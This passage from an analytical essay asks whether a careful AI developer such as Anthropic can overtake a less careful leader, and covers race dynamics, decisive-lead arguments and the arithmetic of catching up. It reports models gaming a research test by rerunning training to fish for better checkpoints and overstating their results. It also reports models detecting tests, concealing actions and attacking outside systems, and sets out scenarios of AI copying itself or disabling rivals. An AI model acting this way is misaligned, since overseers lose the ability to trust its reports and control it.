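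The summer's accidents do not settle the comparison either. Amodei described the incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere in the industry as similar to OpenAI's but less severe. He runs Anthropic, so he is not a neutral judge, although he also urged every frontier company to act as if OpenAI's accident had been its own. A company that reports its accidents may also look more careless than one that does not.

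Outside grades of company policies slightly favour Anthropic. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, gave Anthropic the highest overall score of eight companies, but that was only a C+, the same grade as OpenAI's. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI much more capable than people. The assessment was published before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

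Anthropic scored well above xAI on the index but only slightly above OpenAI, so the index is weak evidence that Anthropic is more careful than OpenAI, the company it passed in revenue.

### Whether a careful rival raises others' standards

Anthropic may not need to be much safer than its rivals if competing with it makes them safer too. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". Other companies can copy its published safety methods, and its risk reports can help the public and governments demand more of every developer. When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He doesn't name any practice that spread this way, so the claim is hard to check.

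The best example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version. Some companies also added filters like Anthropic's to stop their models from helping with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union later required frontier developers to publish safety frameworks.

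Anthropic was only partly responsible for other companies adopting such policies. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had helped develop the idea, and the British government asked leading AI companies to publish their policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023. Similarly, Facebook and MySpace signed comparable child-safety agreements within months of each other, but state attorneys general were pressing both. Still, Anthropic gave other companies a working example to copy, which probably made it easier for officials to ask for these policies.

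Anthropic's influence has also been limited. The company admits that its thresholds did little to create agreement about when AI becomes dangerous, and that the federal government has been slow to act. According to Atlas Daily, the physicist Max Tegmark blames the companies and thinks the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Anthropic did endorse California's law in 2025, two years after adopting its own policy. Despite Anthropic's example, xAI did not publish a safety report when it launched Grok 4.

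Lower standards can also spread from one developer to another. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise could also lead others to lower their standards. Mowshowitz asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic can't keep.

A careful company also needs to be near the front to have much influence, and Amodei concedes that leading "accelerates the field". He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead. The Pentagon dispute supports his claim about revenue. There is less outside evidence that Anthropic has given up part of its lead, apart from the recent delay in training.

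The measures that have spread most widely are fairly cheap. Anthropic says it introduced its safeguards against biological weapons at reasonable cost. In September 2026 it joined Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord asks each company for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. Gan points out that it has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI, so in his model it doesn't slow the race.

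## Whether a lead in much more capable AI could be overturned

Facebook took five years to pass MySpace, and Boeing's 707 entered service more than four years after the last Comet 1 crash. A later AI developer might have much less time, because the leader's AI could help build its own successor. In late 2026 the leading American developers were a few months apart at most, close enough for one to pass another. But progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because of AI. If development keeps speeding up, a lag of a few months could become a very large difference in capability.

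### The 2010 argument about Google and Windows

In 2010, users of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, argued over whether older technology markets are a guide to AI. One user pointed out that Google was not the first search engine and Windows was not the first operating system. This user expected the first developer of machine intelligence to have a large but not necessarily decisive advantage, as other computer companies had.

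Another user replied that an AI able to improve itself was a different kind of thing. They compared it to a car made of radioactive metal and plastic explosives that would become a nuclear bomb at full speed, and argued that the Model T Ford's strong sales and lack of any such disaster would not show that this car was safe. The first user answered that programmers had been automating parts of their work for decades and would probably want people to review code for a long time yet. They argued that machines would therefore become very capable before the last person left the process, and that several developers could still be competing at that point.

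That last prediction has held up fairly well. According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published in Britain in November 2026, AI systems now write code, run experiments and test some ideas of their own, but people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

Google and Windows are weaker examples of a later entrant displacing a leader than they seem. Google did overtake a capable leader, AltaVista, but it has since led search for more than 20 years. Windows mostly replaced MS-DOS, which Microsoft already owned, and no rival has displaced it on personal computers since. Both histories suggest that a company can lose by being too early, but also that a leader whose product works can be very hard to displace. Neither Google nor Microsoft had a product that could do its engineers' jobs, as much more capable AI might.

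### Bostrom's decisive lead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument for a permanent lead in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He calls a lead decisive if it would let its holder dominate the world completely. Whether a developer gets such a lead depends largely on how much time separates it from its nearest rival and how long an AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

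At first, people do most of the work of improving an AI, but at some point the AI starts doing most of it, and each improvement makes it better at finding the next. If it then needs only days to far exceed human ability, a rival three months behind will not have begun this stage by the time the leader finishes it. The leader's AI could then use its skill at hacking, persuasion or designing weapons to stop the rival from ever starting. If the same change takes decades, rivals have time to copy, hire and spy, so several projects will probably go through it together. Bostrom thought that a change lasting months or a few years could lead either to one project shutting out its rivals or to several advancing together.

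A country or company with a decisive lead might not use it. From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it did not try to rule the world. Bostrom replied that human leaders hold back because of uncertainty, the consequences of failure and the need to get many other people to cooperate, and that an AI might have fewer of these problems.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disputes an earlier step in the argument. He expects many slightly weaker systems to exist already when human-level AI arrives, which is closer to how AI has developed so far. Rivals would be using those systems for their own research and defence, so the first developer to reach human level would gain only a modest advantage.

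### Alexander's case against racing

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, addressed this question in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, written before GPT-5. He was answering people who oppose slowing AI down because China might win the race.

He first supposes that AI is only as important as electricity, cars or computers. Edison, Benz, Ford and Gates got rich, but every developed country ended up with these technologies, and no inventor's country gained lasting power over the rest. Toyota matters as much today as the companies that started earlier. If AI is like this, a country that falls behind can copy the leader, so coming second is not a disaster.

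Alexander thinks a lead in AI is usually like the United States' lead in stealth bombers. Its enemies still had bombers, only slightly worse ones, and a developer two years behind in AI still has a model, though a weaker one. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either has them or doesn't. AI would be like nuclear weapons only if an AI reached some threshold and then improved itself extremely fast, which Alexander doubts will happen while computing power is the main constraint.

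He argues that if it did happen, winning would be little comfort. Developers normally find and fix a system's faults at one level of ability before moving to the next. An AI that rewrote itself many times in a night would skip a million levels, so nobody could expect it to still do what its makers wanted. People who say AI is just another technology therefore have no reason to race, and people who expect it to improve explosively should worry first about keeping control. Alexander complains that many people combine the parts of each view that support going faster.

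He does accept one reason to race. If somebody learned how to make such a system safe, the best outcome would be for everyone to adopt the method, and the second best would be for the people using it to get there first. Beyond that, he cares less about who wins. He thinks anyone with almost unlimited wealth who isn't a sadist could let everybody else live well, and he expects Xi Jinping, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg would all meet that standard.

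This last step requires a great deal of trust in one winner, since nobody could remove a ruler who turned out worse than expected. A larger problem is that the argument skips a case between its two main ones, in which an AI might take a year or two to go from helping researchers to replacing them. Its makers would then have some chance to find faults at each level of capability, and a lead of a few months could still matter a lot. A careful developer's chance of overtaking the leader depends mostly on what happens in this case.

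### How long it takes to catch up

Suppose a follower has reached the level the leader had six months ago and improves 1.25 times as fast as the leader. Each month it gains a quarter of a month on the leader, so it catches up after 6 ÷ 0.25 = 24 months. If being careful slows it by a tenth, it improves 1.25 × 0.9 = 1.125 times as fast as the leader and needs 6 ÷ 0.125 = 48 months.

| Speed the follower gives up to be careful | Speed relative to the leader | Months to catch up |
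|---|---|---|
| None | 1.25 | 24 |
| 2% | 1.225 | 27 |
| 10% | 1.125 | 48 |
| 20% | 1.00 | Never |

A small loss of speed matters so much because the follower catches up only by the difference between its speed and the leader's. In the third row, the follower loses a tenth of its speed, which is half of its advantage over the leader.

This calculation assumes that both developers improve at a steady rate. If AI speeds up its own development, they may follow the same accelerating curve, one a few months after the other. The lag then stays the same while the gap in capability grows. If capability doubles every d months, a leader three months ahead is 2^(3/d) times as capable as the follower.

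| Time for capability to double | Leader's capability compared with a follower three months behind |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.19 times |
| 6 months | 1.41 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |

No real measure of AI ability can be doubled this neatly, but the direction is clear enough. Customers might hardly notice the difference between the leader and the follower at the top of the table. By the bottom, the leader might be able to do things the follower could neither match nor defend against.

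Even then, a later entrant could win if its AI improved itself faster, as a reader pointed out in a comment on *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to another of Alexander's essays. Suppose the leader's capability doubles every two months, and a follower that starts three months later doubles every month and a half. The follower catches up 12 months after the leader started, when both are 64 times as capable as at the start. If being more careful cuts the follower's speed by a tenth, it catches up after 18 months, at 512 times the starting level.

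In both versions, the follower wins in theory, but only if the leader doesn't interfere with it for a year or more. As the commenter acknowledged, a leader might use its early profits to buy up the available chips.

### How far apart the developers are

Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). He heads one of those companies and gave this estimate while explaining why a six-week delay was a serious sacrifice, which looks bigger if the lead is shorter.

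Customers can compare only the models they can use, and developers have better ones. On December 4, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published measurements of several unreleased models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, gives the models' scores on an index that combines many tests.

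| Model | Index score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 | 169.9 |
| Unreleased Anthropic model, August 2026 | 175.8 |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 176.4 |
| Anthropic's Fable 5.2 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased Anthropic model, September 2026 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased Anthropic model, November 2026 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's best unreleased model scored 6.9 points higher than its best public model, Fable 5.2, which scored 3.0 points higher than OpenAI's best public model. Scores for Anthropic's unreleased models rose by 3.5 points a month between August and November. At that rate, the first gap is about two months of progress and the second is a little under one month.

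Anthropic tested its own models with their best internal settings and OpenAI's with public ones, so the real gap between the companies may be smaller or reversed. OpenAI also has an unreleased model from November, for which Anthropic has no index score. So nobody outside the two companies can tell which is ahead, or by how much. If Anthropic is ahead, a lead that is hard to overturn would now work in its favour.

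An unreleased AI model matters more to competition than an unfinished jet did in the 1950s, because its developer can already use it. Anthropic uses its strongest model internally, where it can help with research. Rivals can use a leader's best model only if the leader releases it. A developer that holds a model back for safety reasons but keeps using it may therefore be increasing its lead.

### Whether ideas or computing power keep a leader ahead

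A lead based on ideas should be easier to overturn than one based on computing power, because rivals can learn a training method from a published paper or a new employee, but they can't copy a data centre.

Kaplan says better algorithms have recently contributed more than bigger training runs to what Anthropic's models can do. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in a single run. California and New York use the same figure to define frontier models, so their laws could fail to cover some of the most capable ones.

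This seems encouraging for later entrants, whether or not they are careful. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, worries that it also makes dangerous AI harder to contain, because governments would have to watch many smaller computing centres. Another LessWrong user replied that "most" is consistent with the strongest models, such as Fable, having used more.

But the final training run is only part of the cost of a model. Developers also need computing power to try out ideas, generate training data and run the AI systems that help with research. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's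 spending has been growing threefold a year.

Computing power may also become more valuable as AI takes over research, because a company with more chips can run more AI researchers. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) applies this to countries, arguing that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times the computing power, rather than a few months' lead in research, so it could slow down without losing its advantage. The same reasoning suggests that a small company would find it harder to catch a large one.

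A new training method can still change which developer leads. Developers first train a model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and then improve it with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results on tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 were equally good at predicting text, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's index and GPT-4o scored 127. A follower that found the next such method first could pass a leader without matching its pretraining, at least until the leader copied the method.

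### What safety work costs

Alexander has estimated that proposed safety rules would add 1% to 2% to the cost of training, according to *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. The reply bases this on about $25 million for testing and $25 billion for training, but that would add only 0.1%, so at least one of the figures must be wrong or incomplete. If care slowed the follower by 2%, catching up would take 27 months instead of 24.

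The author replies that direct cost is the wrong measure, because staff also have to wait for approvals and change their plans. Facebook's 2,000 lawyers and legal staff make up 2.5% of its workforce, and he thinks they slow the rest of the company by much more than that. He doesn't measure the slowdown, so the figure of a tenth of a developer's speed remains a guess.

Anthropic's six-week delay, about 12% of a year, suggests a similar figure. A developer that lost that much time every year would need 57 months to close the six-month lag in the example. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from its frontier teams to work such as alignment, which tries to make models do what people intend.

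Anthropic could still make progress during six weeks without pretraining. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining its latest models and would spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Kaplan's charts, which came out four days later, include a new internal model from November. That doesn't prove the suspicion, but it makes the delay look like less of a setback.

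Limiting computing power would cause a much longer delay. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a 15% cap on the share of computing power used to make models more capable, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI improving itself) by about a year. They intend the cap for the whole industry. If one company adopted it alone, the delay could be longer than its lead.

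Making a model more capable may also make it somewhat safer with little extra work. Anthropic used automated tests to score four recent models for misbehaviour, where lower scores are better. The larger models did better, with scores ranging from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan called this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at detecting that it was being tested. A model that behaves well because it detects a test might behave worse elsewhere.

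### A limit that would let followers catch up

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on how well a model predicts text. Each developer would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Such limits would close gaps between companies. If the leader had to wait at a limit for six months, a follower three months behind would get there halfway through the wait. A rule that halved everyone's speed would lengthen the gaps, since the same follower would need six months instead of three to reach the leader's present level. A fixed limit therefore gives followers their best chance of catching up, whether they are careful or careless.

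Kaplan objects that prediction is the wrong thing to limit. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores lower on Anthropic's index, at 137 to o3's 149. A limit set between them would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, and allowed o3. Developers could also make their models look worse at prediction without losing customers. He fears that they would rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat. He wants limits based on several measures, including tests of the finished model and how much AI is speeding up research.

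### How much AI research AI can do

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe Epoch AI's test of whether AI could produce a research result without human help. Two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access, and had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results.

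GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 35% of the human method's improvement. Its method slowed training, so with equal training time the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 privately wrote that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their reports overstated the results, so a person would have to check everything they did.

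The training data of newer models probably included the human method, but the models still failed to match it. The test covers only one discovery, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier. Still, the result is good evidence that AI could not yet run a research programme on its own.

AI can speed up research without replacing researchers. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes tracking what share of its research and development is done by AI, and plans to have outside evaluators monitor the figures.

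The evaluation group METR had unusual access to Anthropic's staff and data when it studied AI's effect on the company's progress. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup. METR saw no obstacle that would clearly stop the pace from rising further. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check how well that evidence supports the conclusions.

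Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on that report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the cause. Anthropic told investors only that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

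Suppose research now runs at twice its old speed, and each further year's worth of progress, measured at the old speed, doubles the speed again. The first year's worth takes six months, the second takes three months, and the third takes six weeks. If this pattern continued indefinitely, all the stages together would fit into 12 months. By the time the leader had finished them, a follower three months behind would have finished only two. In reality, experiments take time and chips run short, so the pattern would break down somewhere, but nobody knows where.

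Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, the document it filed before selling shares to the public, as saying that the company's main plan is to "close the loop", so that AI builds better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Companies have legal reasons to list every way they might fail. But if he has read it correctly, Anthropic believes that a developer can't stay competitive without the feedback that Bostrom thought could make a lead permanent.

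In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that Claude models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A model with hidden faults could damage that research or pass its faults on to later models. Anthropic adds that models have become better at concealing their actions, so it may become harder to measure whether they are safe. A developer that uses AI for safety work to keep up could become less careful without deciding to.

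### When the leader's accident can help a follower

After the Comet crashes, British investigators published the cause, and other manufacturers could use the findings. An AI accident would help a careful follower in this way only if the world survived it and people could trace it to the leader.

Some possible accidents fail the first test. Withdrawing a product might not stop an AI that had already copied itself widely, and an engineered disease would keep spreading even after people knew which model had helped design it. A follower would also gain nothing from an accident that killed its customers. Nolan reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and of harm too large for the whole insurance industry to cover.

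Other accidents would be survivable but hard to trace to one developer. Even when the cause is clear, an accident can hurt a company that wasn't responsible. Anthropic warns investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could affect it, even if its own models were not the cause (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Toyota was similarly affected when Uber's test car killed a pedestrian.

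These conditions reduce the follower's opportunity. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader has a 30% chance of a serious accident, that half of such accidents would be too big to recover from, and that investigators could trace half of the rest to the leader. There is then a 7.5% chance of an accident that might help the follower and a 15% chance of one that ruins everybody. If the worst accidents make up a larger share of the total as models become more capable, the leader's carelessness will become more dangerous and less useful to the follower.

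The findings of an AI inquiry might also come too late to be useful. The British inquiry published its findings about a year after the crash off Elba, and jet airliners changed little in that time. If AI capability doubled every month, the leader's system would be about 4,000 times as capable after a year, and the findings might describe a kind of system that nobody used any more. Investigators would have to work much faster, or developers would have to stop until the investigation ended.

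The accidents of summer 2026 met both conditions. When OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems, the harm was limited and everyone knew the agents were OpenAI's. Yet OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly half that quarter, helped by better models and lower prices. Its customers had not been hurt, no regulator took its models off the market, and Anthropic had incidents of its own.
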